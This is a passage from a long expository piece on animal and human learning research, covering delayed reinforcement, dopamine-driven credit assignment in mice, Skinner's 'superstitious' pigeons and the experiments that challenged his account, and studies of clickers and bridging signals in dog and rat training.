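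A much shorter delay can change the response itself. Lattal's review describes experiments in which food came half a second after a pigeon pecked a disc. That is long enough for a pigeon to peck again, so food often arrived after a quick burst of pecks, and the delay rewarded bursts instead of single pecks. An observer who counted pecks might have thought the training was working well, since the pigeon was still pecking the right disc.

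### What a burst of dopamine strengthens

Levers and discs record only a small part of what an animal does, but researchers need to record nearly all of its behaviour to see what else a reward strengthens. In *Dynamic behaviour restructuring mediates dopamine-dependent credit assignment*, Tang, Paixao and colleagues (2023) used wireless motion sensors to record mice wandering around an open enclosure. Software sorted each mouse's behaviour into more than 30 types of movement, and the researchers chose one as the target.

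The reward was a release of dopamine, a chemical that certain brain cells give off after an unexpected reward and that helps strengthen the behaviour leading to it. In 15 mice, the researchers had made these cells sensitive to light. Whenever a mouse made the target movement, flickering light from a fibre in its brain stimulated the cells for 0.6 seconds. In tests, this released dopamine much as a taste of sugar did. Another 10 mice received the light, but their cells did not respond to it. No mouse had to approach a lever or stop to eat, so these activities could not interfere with the movement or be reinforced along with it.

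The stimulated mice made the target movement significantly more often after only 10 to 15 stimulations. They also made similar movements more often and very different ones less often. The control mice showed no such changes. The software mistook a similar movement for the target only about once in 98,000 stimulations, so the mice were learning to repeat movements that had almost never triggered the reward.

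With further stimulation, the target became the most common movement, and many of the moderately similar ones declined again, but most of the movements closest to the target stayed more frequent than before. A trainer who stopped early might therefore get a range of similar movements instead of the intended one, and one who continued would probably still get the most similar movements along with it.

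Timing mattered as well as similarity. Before training, some movements tended to come shortly before the target, and these were also more likely to increase. Tang and colleagues then looked at changes from one movement to another in windows of 1.2 seconds. Changes that usually happened during the dopamine stimulation, or up to 1.2 seconds before it, became more frequent, but those that usually happened afterwards did not.

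If people usually give feedback 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after a behaviour, a reward that late could still strengthen the target movement in a mouse. But it would also strengthen the movements made between the target and the reward, and those under way while the dopamine was being released. The experiment did not test such a delay, because the light came on promptly after every target movement.

To check that the mice could switch movements, Tang and colleagues then rewarded a different one. The mice made the new target movement more often, and the old one fell back to its original rate. When the researchers delivered the same number of stimulations per minute at random times, the mice made the new movement less often, but it recovered once the stimulation was linked to it again. Occurring within a few seconds of dopamine was therefore not enough to keep a movement frequent if the reward was just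 as likely to come at other times.

In a further experiment, a new group of 15 stimulated mice had to make two movements in order. The second movement triggered the light, but only if the mouse had already made the first. The mice could do other things in between, so the time between the movements depended on their habits. Some naturally made the two close together, while others left a long gap.

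Fourteen of the 15 mice eventually reached a set rate of performing the sequence. Mice that made the two movements close together in time from the start learned quickly and refined both at about the same time. Those with long gaps between the movements refined the later one first. During training, the earlier movement began to occur closer to the reward. When the typical gap fell below about 2 to 4 seconds, the slow learners often improved suddenly, and they singled out the earlier movement only after that.

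The pattern remained when Tang and colleagues compared mice after equal numbers of stimulations, so the slow learners were not slow merely because they had received fewer rewards. The similarity of the two movements did not explain the pattern either. However, the researchers did not assign the gaps, so mice that naturally left long gaps might have learned more slowly for some other reason. An experiment that imposed different gaps on otherwise similar mice would give stronger evidence.

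Tang and colleagues also point out that a mouse in an empty enclosure has fewer things to do than one in the wild. With a larger range of behaviour, refinement might take longer. The artificial release of dopamine was similar but not identical to the effect of sugar, so the exact window could differ with natural rewards.

### Short windows and long delays

Experiments on individual brain cells also support this short window. *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* (2026), which applies such findings to behavioural therapy, describes an experiment in which dopamine strengthened connections between cells only if it arrived about 0.3 to 2 seconds after the cells had received a signal. This leaves open how Lattal and Gleeson's animals could learn with delays of 30 seconds.

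The slow learners in Tang's experiment suggest one way that credit can gradually reach a behaviour that occurred well before the reward. The reward may strengthen whatever comes just before it, leading the animal to repeat the earlier steps closer to the reward. This works less well with a resetting delay, because the animal cannot move the response any closer to the food. It would have to learn a chain of behaviour that fills the wait, or use a longer-lasting memory of the response.

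Some brain areas seem to matter only when the reward is delayed. In the two-lever experiment, one group of rats had damage to the nucleus accumbens core, a region that receives dopamine. They learned as well as other rats when food came immediately, but less well when it came 10 or 20 seconds later. With the 20-second delay, they also waited slightly longer between their latest press and the food than the other rats did, but the difference in learning remained after the researchers accounted for the time between each rat's latest press and its collection of the food. Damage after training also reduced pressing for delayed food but not for immediate food, so the region appears to do more than help the animal first learn that pressing brings food.

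Other brain signals may mark the response that earned the reward. In *Striatal Acetylcholine Dip-Rebound Is Induced by Direct-Pathway Neurons and Encode Action-Outcome Contingency* (2026), mice pressed a lever and got food 5 seconds later. Dopamine rose when the food arrived but hardly changed at the press. Some cells in the striatum, a brain region involved in choosing actions, became active just after the press, and levels of acetylcholine, another chemical, dipped and then recovered. These signals could help the brain remember the press until the food comes. But the mice had already learned to press for immediate food, so the recordings do not show how an untrained animal would learn which behaviour earned the delayed food.

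The time between rewards affects learning too. Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, played thirsty mice a short tone and gave them sugar water about a second later. One group waited 60 seconds for the next tone and another waited 600 seconds. The mice with short waits took an average of 94 pairings to start licking in anticipation at the tone, while those with long waits took 8.8. Both groups needed about the same total training time, so nine tenths of the short-wait group's pairings had apparently made no difference.

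The same pattern appeared when Burke and colleagues compared waits of 30 and 300 seconds. The mice needed about 176 pairings with the shorter wait and 17 with the longer one. Dopamine responses to the tone also developed in about a tenth as many pairings when rewards came a tenth as often. Experiments with mild punishments gave similar results. Mice that received shocks three times as far apart learned to fear the signal in a third as many pairings.

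On this evidence, experimenters who let rewards become rarer as they lengthen the delay may underestimate how much the delay harms learning. A learner learns more from each reward when rewards are rare, which could partly make up for the reward's lateness. The number of rewards a learner has received is also a poor guide to how far its mistakes should have faded. However, Burke and colleagues studied signals that came before a reward, not behaviour that earned it, so a trainer who gives a dog half as many biscuits cannot assume that it will learn twice as much from each one.

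Researchers disagree about how the brain produces these effects. Burke and colleagues explain their results with a model in which each reward prompts the animal to look back and learn what tends to come before it. Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025), in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, emphasise contingency, meaning how well a signal predicts the reward that follows. They weakened the contingency in mice and found that it explained both the animals' behaviour and their dopamine signals. In both accounts, the animal learns more than what happened just before each reward, which could help it ignore events that preceded a reward only by coincidence.

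Individual dopamine cells also differ in how strongly they respond to delayed rewards. Neuroscience News' *Brain's Reward Center Tracks Not Just What, But When Rewards Arrive* reports that some respond mainly to rewards expected within seconds, while others give weight to rewards a minute or more away. This could help an animal choose between food now and food later. But valuing future rewards over a wide range of delays would not by itself let the animal work out which past behaviour produced a reward.

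### Shaping by hand

In all of these experiments, a machine decided when the learner had earned a reward. A human trainer often has to teach a behaviour that the animal does not yet perform, by rewarding movements that come closer and closer to it. Psychologists call this shaping. For example, a trainer shaping a pigeon to peck a disc might give it food for turning towards the disc, then only for stepping closer, and finally only for touching the disc.

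Lattal's review reports a test of hand-shaping with delayed food. Hand-shaping worked within an hour when the delay was 1 second, but with a 10-second delay it failed with one pigeon over more than ten sessions.

The length of the delay cannot fully explain this, because Lattal and Gleeson's animals learned with delays as long or longer. Their apparatus rewarded the same response throughout, so an animal that made the response by chance could be rewarded for it repeatedly, while its behaviour between response and reward varied. During shaping, the trainer keeps changing what earns the food. The pigeon might receive only a few rewards for turning before the trainer starts requiring a step. Even with prompt rewards, Tang's mice needed 10 to 15 rewards before the target movement clearly increased, and more before similar movements declined.

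Late food can also disrupt the next stage of shaping. If the pigeon turns towards the disc and then circles away before the food arrives, the food may strengthen circling. The bird then spends less time near the disc, and the trainer has fewer useful movements to reward. A trainer may respond by accepting a poorer movement, which again changes what the bird must do to get food, whereas a machine that waits for a peck can keep the same rule.

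Skinner wrote in 1953 that "the reinforcement which develops skill must be immediate". Williams argues that the experiments with untrained animals qualify this somewhat. They show that an animal can learn a simple response without immediate reward, but a rat will press a lever by accident. The hand-shaping test is closer to what Skinner had in mind, and in that test a long delay impaired learning much more.

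Consistent rewards can therefore correct much of the confusion a delay causes about which behaviour earned the reward, but the laboratory machines were unusually consistent. They recognised the target almost without error, applied the same rule to every response and kept to the programmed delay. A person who sometimes reacts in half a second and sometimes in two, or who misses some good responses, would give the learner less information about which behaviour is being rewarded. The hand-shaping test included a human trainer's changing standards, but one pigeon's failure at 10 seconds cannot show the delay at which shaping usually starts to fail.

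## Laboratory experiments that give rewards regardless of behaviour

Treats that a trainer hands out on a whim don't depend on what the animal does, unlike the rewards in the experiments on delay. Psychologists imitate this by delivering food on a timer, whatever the animal is doing. Animals fed this way often develop odd routines, and researchers have argued since 1948 about whether chance pairings of behaviour with food cause them.

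### Skinner's pigeons

In *'Superstition' in the Pigeon*, Skinner kept pigeons at 75% of their well-fed weight and put them in a cage for a few minutes a day. A clock swung a food tray within reach for five seconds at regular intervals, typically every 15 seconds, regardless of what the bird did.

Six of the eight birds developed routines so distinct that two observers' counts of them agreed perfectly. One bird turned anticlockwise two or three times between feeds. Another kept thrusting its head into an upper corner of the cage, and a third tossed its head as if lifting an invisible bar. Two swung their heads and bodies like a pendulum, and one made brushing movements towards the floor without touching it. The other two birds had no clear routine. Skinner had not seen any of these movements to any noticeable degree before the feeding began.

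Skinner attributed the routines to coincidence. A bird happens to be doing something when the food appears, so it does that thing more often, which makes it likelier to be doing it when the next food appears. The reward-inaction rule predicts this kind of lock-in. The birds typically repeated their routines five or six times in 15 seconds, so food almost always arrived soon after a repetition. A bird that never pauses also cannot learn that the food would have come anyway.

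Skinner thought accidental conditioning needed short intervals between feedings, for two reasons. Two seconds after the tray withdraws, a pigeon is nearly always close to it and facing the same wall, but ten seconds later it could be anywhere in the cage. Food that returns quickly is therefore more likely to arrive while the bird is doing what it was doing last time. In a long interval the bird also repeats its routine many times without food, which weakens the routine. Feeding once a minute worked much less well than feeding every 15 seconds. Once a bird had a routine, however, Skinner could lengthen the interval, in one case to two minutes, and the bird kept repeating the routine at a high rate.

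Skinner watched another bird for many hours while it got food once a minute. Its routine began as a sharp turn of the head to the left and grew into a hop from the right foot to the left. When he stopped the food, the bird hopped more than 10,000 times before it almost stopped hopping. The hop came back when he resumed the food. He then stopped the food until the hop faded again, and when he resumed it a second time, the bird walked around the cage instead and never hopped again. If the routine arises by chance, restarting the food should sometimes produce a new one, as it did here.

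Skinner concluded that a reward strengthens behaviour through "order and proximity" alone. But he added that a clock set to 15 seconds is not quite neutral, because it favours whatever pigeons often do 15 seconds after eating. Later critics emphasised this qualification.

His report gives little detail. Steele (2019), in *Superstition Experiment (Staddon and Simmelhag 1971)*, points out that it omits the number of sessions, how closely each routine preceded the food, and how the rates of different movements changed. The report's only chart shows the hopping bird. Without those timings, a reader can't check whether the movements that became more frequent were the ones that food had followed.

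### What the birds were doing when the food came

Staddon and Simmelhag (1971) supplied the missing timings in *The "Superstition" Experiment*. An observer pressed buttons to record 16 kinds of activity, which let them plot what each pigeon did in every second after a feed. Four pigeons received free food 64 times a day, either every 12 seconds or at irregular intervals that averaged about 8 seconds. Each bird had 72 to 137 sessions.

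The birds' behaviour settled into two parts. Soon after eating, they turned in circles, flapped their wings or sidestepped along the wall. These "interim activities", as Staddon and Simmelhag called them, varied from bird to bird. Later in the interval, each bird began its "terminal response", which it usually kept up until the food came. All four birds ended up with the same terminal response, pecking at the wall that held the food tray.

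Accidental reinforcement does not easily explain how the pecking began. In the first few sessions, three of the four birds spent most of their time with their heads in the food opening, so food followed this activity more often than any other. According to Steele, one of these birds had its head there for more than 90% of the last two seconds before food during its first seven sessions. At 64 feeds a session, food had followed that posture about 400 times. In the eighth session the bird abruptly started pecking the wall for the first time and largely abandoned the posture. If all that mattered was how soon food followed a behaviour, the bird should have kept its head in the opening.

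Chance pairings might still have helped maintain the pecking, since food regularly followed it once it had started. But the pecking reached nearly full strength almost at once, whereas in Skinner's account, a routine builds up as coincidences accumulate.

The timing of the pecking also followed the likelihood of food. The irregular schedule contained no intervals between 13 and 21 seconds, so a bird still unfed after 13 seconds had to wait several more. Two of the birds pecked slightly less during this gap, and one of them briefly went back to turning in circles. On another schedule, the birds had to peck a disc to get food. The pattern of activities was much the same as with free food, and Staddon and Simmelhag suggested that the requirement mainly determined where the birds pecked.

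Staddon and Simmelhag argued that when food comes at predictable times, animals show food-related behaviour in anticipation, much as Pavlov's dogs salivated at a signal for food. Pigeons peck at food, so they peck when food is due. They conceded that this explanation does not cover every case. One of their birds put its head in the food opening as its terminal response on the irregular schedule, and began to peck only after the schedule changed.

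Their results could fit what Skinner saw, though not his explanation. Interim activities are often more striking than terminal ones, especially early in training, and Skinner may have counted some of them. These activities rarely came just before food, so its arrival could not have strengthened them. The hopping bird is different because it started hopping 10 to 20 seconds after eating and continued until the next feed.

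Some researchers doubt that the later work repeats Skinner's experiment. Ono (1990), in *Superstitious behavior in humans and nonhumans*, objects that it concentrates on animals whose behaviour has already settled. Lattal, writing in Aubrey Daniels International's *Are We Superstitious About "Superstitious" Behavior?*, notes that the patterns depend partly on whether researchers look early or late, and on the details of the cage. Staddon and Simmelhag's own birds were less uniform at first, and three of the four had no single terminal response in their first three sessions. Chance may therefore matter most before behaviour settles, a period that most later experiments passed over. Skinner never withdrew his claim. In the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Upon Further Reflection*, he wrote that he had repeated the demonstration many times, often in lectures, and that the bird's ritual was always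 "of unpredictable topography", meaning that nobody could predict its form.

### Testing whether accident or foraging shapes the routine

In *The Basis of Superstitious Behavior* (1985), Timberlake and Lucas tried to settle the matter with nine experiments. They used a larger cage than usual so that walls and corners would not determine where the birds went, and they fed most of the birds every 15 seconds.

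Their first four pigeons behaved almost identically. After eating, they often circled away from the tray. They then returned to the wall that held it and stepped from side to side, bobbed their heads, swung their necks, scratched with their feet and bumped the wall with their breasts. This behaviour emerged within the first two sessions. None of the birds pecked the wall.

Nearly every movement on Skinner's list occurs somewhere in this sequence. Timberlake and Lucas suspect that Skinner picked out each bird's most conspicuous movement and treated it as unique to that bird. Some of their own birds scratched more and others swung their necks more, but they shared most of the components.

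Four further experiments, each with four birds, changed the procedure in ways that ought to matter if accidental rewards create or maintain the behaviour at the wall:

| Change | What accidental reinforcement predicts | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Train two birds to peck the wall and two to turn, then give free food | Food often follows the trained response, which persists | The trained response fell quickly and behaviour at the wall became dominant |
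| Stop the food for 12 sessions, then restart it | New accidents produce new routines | The birds soon returned to their usual behaviour at the wall |
| Give food as soon as a bird has stayed by the tray for 3 seconds, without raising the rate of food | Behaviour at the wall increases sharply | No consistent change |
| Cancel the food if the bird goes near the tray | Behaviour at the wall does not develop | All four birds developed it at first; one kept it up, one soon stood aside, and two gradually did it less |

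The strongest evidence about how the behaviour starts is that the birds approached the wall even though doing so cancelled their food. Reward could not have taught them to do this. Three of the birds later approached it less, which suggests that consequences affect whether the behaviour continues. Even then, the birds stood to one side or circled, as other pigeons had done when given free food, rather than inventing new routines.

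Timberlake and Lucas concluded that frequent food triggers parts of the pigeon's inherited food-searching behaviour, and that the surroundings determine which parts appear. To test this, they moved the tray to a hole in the middle of the floor, where a pigeon would more naturally find grain. Two of the four birds walked in circles around the centre with their heads down, like pigeons foraging on the ground. A third spent most of its time at a side wall, and the fourth did some of each. The foraging explanation does not clearly predict the behaviour of these last two birds.

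Timberlake and Lucas also considered a compromise, in which food first brings out a shared behaviour and chance pairings with food then shape it. If so, birds should grow less alike over time, because each experiences different pairings. The two researchers had the opposite impression, that behaviour varied more at the start and then converged, but they had not measured this precisely.

Timberlake and Lucas's results also fit poorly with Staddon and Simmelhag's account, because pecking was so rare. When they ran four birds for 50 sessions, two eventually pecked the wall, in about a fifth of the observations. With a different breed, one bird in four pecked persistently. Anticipating food therefore seems to produce a range of searching movements, of which pecking is only one.

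If inherited foraging habits produce the routines, different species should develop different routines, while members of one species should behave alike. Fernandez and Timberlake (2020), in *Superstition revisited*, gave free food at fixed intervals to male and female pigeons, roller pigeons, ring-necked doves and bantam chickens. They found no individual routines, only foraging behaviour typical of the species. Ingvarsson and Fernandez (2022), in *Bridging the gap between laboratory and applied research on response‐independent schedules*, report that the chickens almost exclusively scratched and pecked at the floor, while the doves behaved much like pigeons.

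### Keeping up a response that once worked

Free food may be better at maintaining an existing response than at creating a new one. In a 1970 experiment by Neuringer, untrained pigeons earned food for their first three pecks at a disc. After that, food came at irregular times whatever they did, and they kept pecking.

Each peck in that experiment also produced a flash of light, which might have become rewarding in itself. In a later replication without the flash, the pigeons still kept pecking, but food rarely if ever arrived at the moment of a peck. The exact coincidence that Skinner described therefore could not explain why they continued. The cause could have been food arriving close to the time of a peck, or something about pecking itself.

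Pecking is a poor test of whether accidental rewards strengthen behaviour, because pigeons also peck for other reasons. If a disc lights up shortly before each delivery of food, pigeons will start pecking it without being trained to. Ingvarsson and Fernandez note that the birds continue even when a peck cancels the food, and argue that lights may have prompted much of the pecking that earlier experimenters attributed to accidental rewards. Timberlake and Lucas likewise suggest that training turns the disc into a target for the bird's natural feeding movements.

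Other experimenters gave pigeons longer training in pecking for food before delivering the food whether or not they pecked. Eldridge, Pear and colleagues (1988), in *Effects of prior response-contingent reinforcement on superstitious behavior*, write that pecking in such experiments usually continued at a reduced rate, whereas Ingvarsson and Fernandez emphasise that it often fell nearly to zero. In both accounts, pecking fell when it no longer earned the food, so chance pairings of pecking and food did not sustain it as well as earned rewards had.

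Eldridge and colleagues therefore taught three pigeons something they would not otherwise do. Cameras tracked each bird's head 30 times a second. The birds first received free food every 15 seconds for 10 to 13 sessions, and all three stayed near the feeder, moving back and forth along the wall. To get food, they then had to raise their heads into an invisible sphere, 3 centimetres across, near the back of the cage, which none of them had been seen to do before. After they had learned this, the food was free again for another 20 to 33 sessions.

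The old response partly survived. By the end, the birds tended to head towards the sphere just after eating and then return to the feeder wall before the next food arrived. Two did this consistently, while in the third the habit had almost disappeared by the eighteenth session but then recovered moderately. With only three birds, the experiment can show that a response may last for weeks after it stops being useful, but not how often this happens.

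The surviving trips to the sphere came early in the interval, well before the food. Eldridge and colleagues suggest that the bird had acquired a chain of behaviour, in which food strengthened the movements at the feeder and, through them, the trip that regularly came before. As evidence, they note that the birds alternated between the two parts for several sessions before joining them into a sequence. When the food stopped, the sequence broke up into its parts again, as trained chains do.

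They also noticed that the amount of food a bird got still depended partly on where it stood. The tray stayed up for only five seconds, so a bird waiting beside it ate sooner and got more than one at the back of the cage. This advantage could help to explain why pigeons in so many experiments end up near the feeder. It also weakens the argument that uniform behaviour must be inherited, because all the birds faced the same incentive. It does not explain details such as neck swinging and scratching, or why birds approached the tray when doing so cancelled the food.

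### Can a pigeon tell whether it caused the food?

In 1978 the psychologist Peter Killeen found that pigeons could usually tell whether they had just switched off a light. He was testing the suggestion, from Skinner's account, that pigeons cannot distinguish a reward they produced from one that merely followed their behaviour. Sometimes a peck at a lit disc turned off its light, and sometimes the light went off by itself. The pigeon then chose between two other discs, one correct if its peck had been the cause and the other correct if not. The birds chose correctly 80% to 90% of the time. They were more likely to indicate that they had caused the change when they had pecked very recently, and they leaned towards whichever choice brought the larger reward.

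In 2023, Gomes-Ng, Cowie and Elliffe repeated the experiment with six pigeons and three kinds of event (*Is superstitious responding a matter of detectability?*). The birds judged most accurately when the event was a light going off, less accurately when the whole cage went dark for three seconds, and least accurately when it was three seconds of food. Extra training did not remove the difference. Eating may disrupt a bird's memory of what it did just before. Earlier work had found that accuracy also fell as the food lasted longer.

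A pigeon can therefore often tell coincidence from cause, but it is worst at this with the reward that superstition experiments use. Gomes-Ng and colleagues found that pigeons had no general tendency to treat their own responses as the cause of a reward. The birds did so when they already preferred that side, and the researchers conclude that superstitious behaviour can come from a bias towards responding rather than from a failure to notice that the response has no effect. This fits the evolutionary model of superstition, in which a response that takes little effort can be worth making even if it seldom works.

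### Free points for people

Experiments with people avoid the problem of the pigeon's feeding habits but have another, because people form theories about what they are supposed to do. In Ono's 1987 experiment, which Ingvarsson and Fernandez review, 20 students sat in front of three levers. Rewards came every 30 or 60 seconds, at fixed or irregular times, whatever the students did. Three of the 20 students developed consistent superstitious behaviour.

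In *Behavior and illusions* (Benvenuti, de Toledo and colleagues, 2018), ten people worked alone at a computer for three sessions of about six and a half minutes. They could click on a coloured rectangle. While it was one colour, they received 10 points from time to time regardless of their clicks, and while it was another, they received none. The instructions were to find out what they had to do to earn points, which implied that the points depended on their actions.

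Eight of the ten people clicked less by the third session than in the first. Their median rating of their own control, on a scale from 0 to 10, fell from 5 to 0. A few still believed they had some control, including one who clicked several times as fast as anyone else and rated their control at 7 or 8 throughout. Most people clicked about as much when no points were coming as when they were, so chance pairings of clicks and points did not lead them to click more at the times when points came.

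People were more likely to keep clicking when they had someone to copy than when they worked alone. Benvenuti and colleagues had 28 more participants take turns in four chains. Each chain began with an actor who clicked only during the periods when points came. Each participant watched the person before them, then took over while the next participant watched. In the two chains that kept the same colours throughout, all but one participant copied the actor's pattern. People in the chains also rated their own control higher than people who worked alone did. However, each of them worked for only one session, so they might have given up in a second or third, as most of the solitary clickers did.

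Rey and colleagues ran two experiments, each with nine students, in which rewards came regardless of clicks or similar responses. They calculated the contingency, or how strongly the rewards depended on the responses. In the first experiment, three students temporarily responded more, but the effect did not recur when the researchers repeated the condition. The average contingency was −0.55, meaning rewards were less likely after the response than at other times. In the second, rewards happened to be more likely after the response in a single session for four students, and again any effect did not recur. The students hardly ever experienced a long run of favourable coincidences, so the experiments don't show what one would do.

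Ratings of control are weaker evidence than behaviour, because confidence in a method does not show that a reward strengthened it. In a 2003 experiment by Aeschleman and colleagues, some people tried to keep the word "good" on a screen and others tried to stop the word "bad" from appearing. Nothing they did affected the words. Those who had to prevent "bad" were most confident of having found a method when the word appeared only every six minutes or never, so that nearly anything they did seemed to work.

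In the clearest human case, people earned the reward, but not with the useless behaviour they learned. Catania and Cutts, in *Experimental control of superstitious responding in humans* (1963), gave people two buttons. Pressing one earned a reward about every 30 seconds, and pressing the other never did. Most people pressed both. The reward for the working button often followed a useless press, as it did for the rats that pressed a useless lever before the working one.

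Catania and Cutts then added a changeover delay, so that a press on the working button was not rewarded until some time had passed since the last press on the useless one. This reduced or eliminated the useless presses. Because the delay separated these presses from the reward, the result is good evidence that people had kept making them because they came shortly before rewards. Ingvarsson and Fernandez more cautiously suggest that the new rule might have changed behaviour in some other way. Some people who had the delay from the start still developed complicated superstitions, perhaps because they included the wait in their routine.

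### Free rewards in therapy

Behaviour therapists have tested rewards that don't depend on behaviour on a larger scale, though not to study superstition. A child might hit itself because this brings attention. The therapist instead gives attention at regular times, so the child no longer has to hit itself to get it. Some of this attention would still follow a blow by chance, and if accidental reinforcement were powerful, that would maintain the habit.

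In practice the treatment usually works. Ingvarsson and Fernandez cite a meta-analysis that found a large average reduction in problem behaviour (effect size −1.58), and they know of no study in which it gave a patient a new superstition. Therapists have occasionally seen signs of accidental reinforcement, which disappeared quickly once the therapist held back any reward due within a few seconds of the problem behaviour.

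The absence of new superstitions is weaker evidence than the reduction in old habits. Therapists generally recorded only the problem behaviour and a few alternatives, such as following instructions, so they could have missed an odd gesture that became more frequent. Free rewards also reduce the problem behaviour in ways other than failing to reinforce it. A child with plenty of attention has less reason to seek it, and food or company can prompt activities that leave less time for hitting.

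### How to tell an accident from a prior tendency

Chance pairing can help keep a response going, as the useless button and perhaps the invisible sphere show. There is much less evidence that it commonly creates new behaviour. An animal that develops a stable, odd routine when rewards come regardless of what it does may be doing what its species does when food is near, or what an earlier trainer taught it.

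To find out whether accidentally timed rewards taught a learner its routine, an experimenter needs to record the learner's whole repertoire in the same surroundings before any rewards arrive. Staddon and Simmelhag gave their untrained birds up to 15 sessions without food for this purpose. Even a thorough baseline can miss behaviour that only food brings out, so the experimenter should also compare many individuals. If nearly all of them develop the same routine, separate accidents are an unlikely cause.

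To test whether accidental timing shapes a pigeon's routine, experimenters have to record the time of every reward and every behaviour, not only the behaviour that eventually stands out. Suppose a pigeon spends 20% of its time turning. By chance alone, about 20% of early rewards should arrive while it is turning. If these coincidences shape the routine, turning should increase more in birds that happened to get more than their share of rewards while turning than in the others. If it increases equally in both groups, the coincidences made no difference. A description of what the birds were doing at the end is not enough to make this comparison.

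Experimenters can also test whether a reward is driving a behaviour by cancelling or postponing the reward whenever the behaviour occurs. If the behaviour persists, something else is probably driving it. In one experiment, three-month-old babies babbled about as much when they got attention regardless of what they did as when they had to babble to earn it. They babbled just as much when the experimenters gave attention only after five seconds of silence. The attention itself seems to have prompted the babbling, though an observer who had seen only the free attention might have called it superstitious.

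If the behaviour stops, the result is harder to interpret, because cancelling rewards also makes them rarer. A yoked partner, which gets rewards at the same times regardless of its own behaviour, can show how much of the decline comes from the lower reward rate.

The most direct test would be to choose at random which behaviour the early rewards follow. An experimenter could time the first few free rewards to follow a left turn in half the animals and a right turn in the other half, then deliver the rest by the clock, regardless of behaviour. Both groups would have the same species, cage and rate of food, so a lasting difference in turning direction could only come from the early pairings.

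## Experiments with clickers and other signals that fill the delay

A trainer who can't get food to an animal quickly can usually make a sound quickly instead. In 1951 Skinner recommended sounding a toy cricket as soon as a dog made the right movement, and then giving the dog food. Many dog trainers now do the same with a clicker, a handheld device that clicks when pressed.

*How clicker training works* (Feng, Howell and Bennett, 2016) describes a 1948 experiment in which Grice taught rats to choose between black and white. Rats that got food immediately needed a median of 20 trials, and rats that got it 5 seconds late needed 580. When the food was just as late but an immediate signal showed that it was coming, rats needed 155. The signal removed about three quarters of the trials that the delay had added.

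### Three explanations

Trainers often use "secondary reinforcer", "marker" and "bridge" interchangeably for the click. *Function matters* (2018), a review of this vocabulary, notes that laboratory researchers use the words differently. Each term implies a different reason why a click might help.

The click may be a conditioned reinforcer, a stimulus that has become rewarding because it has often come with another reward. In that case the dog gets a small reward immediately and the food later. According to the marking explanation, a striking event makes an animal search its memory for what it has just done, so it remembers that behaviour better when the food arrives. A bridging stimulus fills the time between the behaviour and the food.

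The explanations differ in what they predict when the signal has no history with food, or when it follows wrong responses as well as right ones:

| Explanation | Signal with no history of food | Signal after right and wrong responses |
|---|---|---|
| Conditioned reinforcer | No help until the animal links it with food | Little help, because it rewards errors too |
| Marking | Helps | Helps, because the animal remembers both choices better |
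| Bridging | Helps if it fills the gap | May help, by connecting each choice with its outcome |

Bridging also predicts that a signal lasting for most of the delay will work better than a brief one, so a click should be a poor bridge. Feng and colleagues suggest that a click might be best for marking, and a whistle or a long tone for bridging. More than one explanation could be right, since a sound can both reward an animal and catch its attention.

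### Laboratory tests

There is good evidence that a signal paired with food can become rewarding enough to teach new behaviour without food, though the effect is brief. Skinner gave four rats 60 pairings of a sound with food, then put a lever in the cage for the first time. Pressing it produced the sound but no food. The rats pressed rapidly at first but had nearly stopped after 30 to 50 presses. McCall and Burgin (2002) found a similar pattern in horses that could push a flap to produce a sound. Horses that had learned to link the sound with food pushed more than the others in the first half hour, but no more in the second half hour.

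Marking is harder to test, because a new signal starts to become linked with food the first time an animal responds correctly. Lieberman and colleagues, who proposed the marking explanation in 1979, avoided this problem by giving the signal after both right and wrong choices. Thomas, Lieberman and others did the same in 1983 with rats in a T-shaped maze. A distinctive event, such as a sound, a light or handling, accompanied every choice, but only one arm of the maze led to food. The rats learned in fewer trials than rats that received no signal. If the signal had acted as a reward, it would have rewarded both choices equally and should not have helped the rats choose between the arms, so the result favours marking.

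B. A. Williams got a different result in 1991. One group of rats received a signal after every choice, another only after correct choices, and a third not at all. The rats that received it only after correct choices learned fastest, while those that received it after every choice did no better than those without it. Williams concluded that the signal worked as a reward. Feng and colleagues are more cautious because Williams's signal may have been less noticeable than the earlier ones. It also hadn't been paired with food before the experiment, so it could not have been rewarding in the first few trials. Marking seems to be possible, but an experimenter can't rely on it.

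The evidence for bridging comes from pigeons, which will peck at a light that regularly precedes food. In a 1982 experiment by Kaplan and Hearst, the birds began to peck sooner if a sound filled the gap between the light and the food. The sound might also have marked the light, so Rescorla compared a long and a short sound after pairing both with food equally often. The long sound, which filled more of the gap, produced stronger pecking. But a longer sound may also be more rewarding, and the birds didn't have to do anything to earn the food in either experiment. The experiments don't show whether a bridge helps an animal work out which of its actions brought a reward.

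Comparisons of signalled and unsignalled delay are closer to a trainer's situation. Browne (2015), in *The Effects of Delayed Positive Reinforcement on Learning in Dogs*, cites two experiments in which rats learned faster and responded more when a tone followed the response that earned delayed food. Such signals also help maintain behaviour an animal has already learned. Khaydarov and Lattal (2026), in *Social Coordination Maintained by Progressive Delay of Coordination-Dependent Reinforcement*, trained pairs of pigeons to peck within half a second of each other for food, then gradually increased the delay before the food arrived. The birds generally coordinated their pecks about as well as they did for immediate food if a signal accompanied the delay, but less well if it didn't. These comparisons show that signals help, but a signal that lasts from the response until the food arrives can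 reward, mark and bridge at the same time, so they can't show which of these functions is responsible.

### Browne's dogs

Browne tested whether a one-second delay, which is common in everyday training, makes a difference to dogs. Each dog was alone in a pen with two boxes that smelled of food. Whenever the dog put its head into the yellow box, it broke an infrared beam and a machine delivered a beep and a piece of food. The blue box did nothing. A screen hid the researcher, so the dog could not pick up hints from their hands or posture. Browne had already taught every dog that a beep meant food was about to drop from the feeder.

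The experiment used three groups of 20 dogs. The first got the beep and the food immediately, the second got both one second late, and the third got the beep immediately and the food one second late. Most dogs had up to two sessions of 30 minutes, though the first four in the second group had three. Browne counted a dog as having learned if it responded ten times in a row with no more than 5 seconds between responses (6 seconds in the groups with a delay), or if it responded steadily for at least three minutes.

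| | Beep and food at once | Beep and food 1 s late | Beep at once, food 1 s late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs that learned | 12 of 20 (60%) | 5 of 20 (25%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| Average time to learn | 9 min 18 s | 24 min 38 s | 29 min 52 s |
| Average responses per minute, once learned | 15.9 | 9.8 | 11.2 |

Judging by the percentages, a one-second delay seems to do serious harm and an immediate beep seems to undo some of it, but the groups were small. Browne's test across all three groups gives p = 0.079. If the timing made no difference, chance alone would produce differences at least this large about 8% of the time, and researchers usually require less than 5%.

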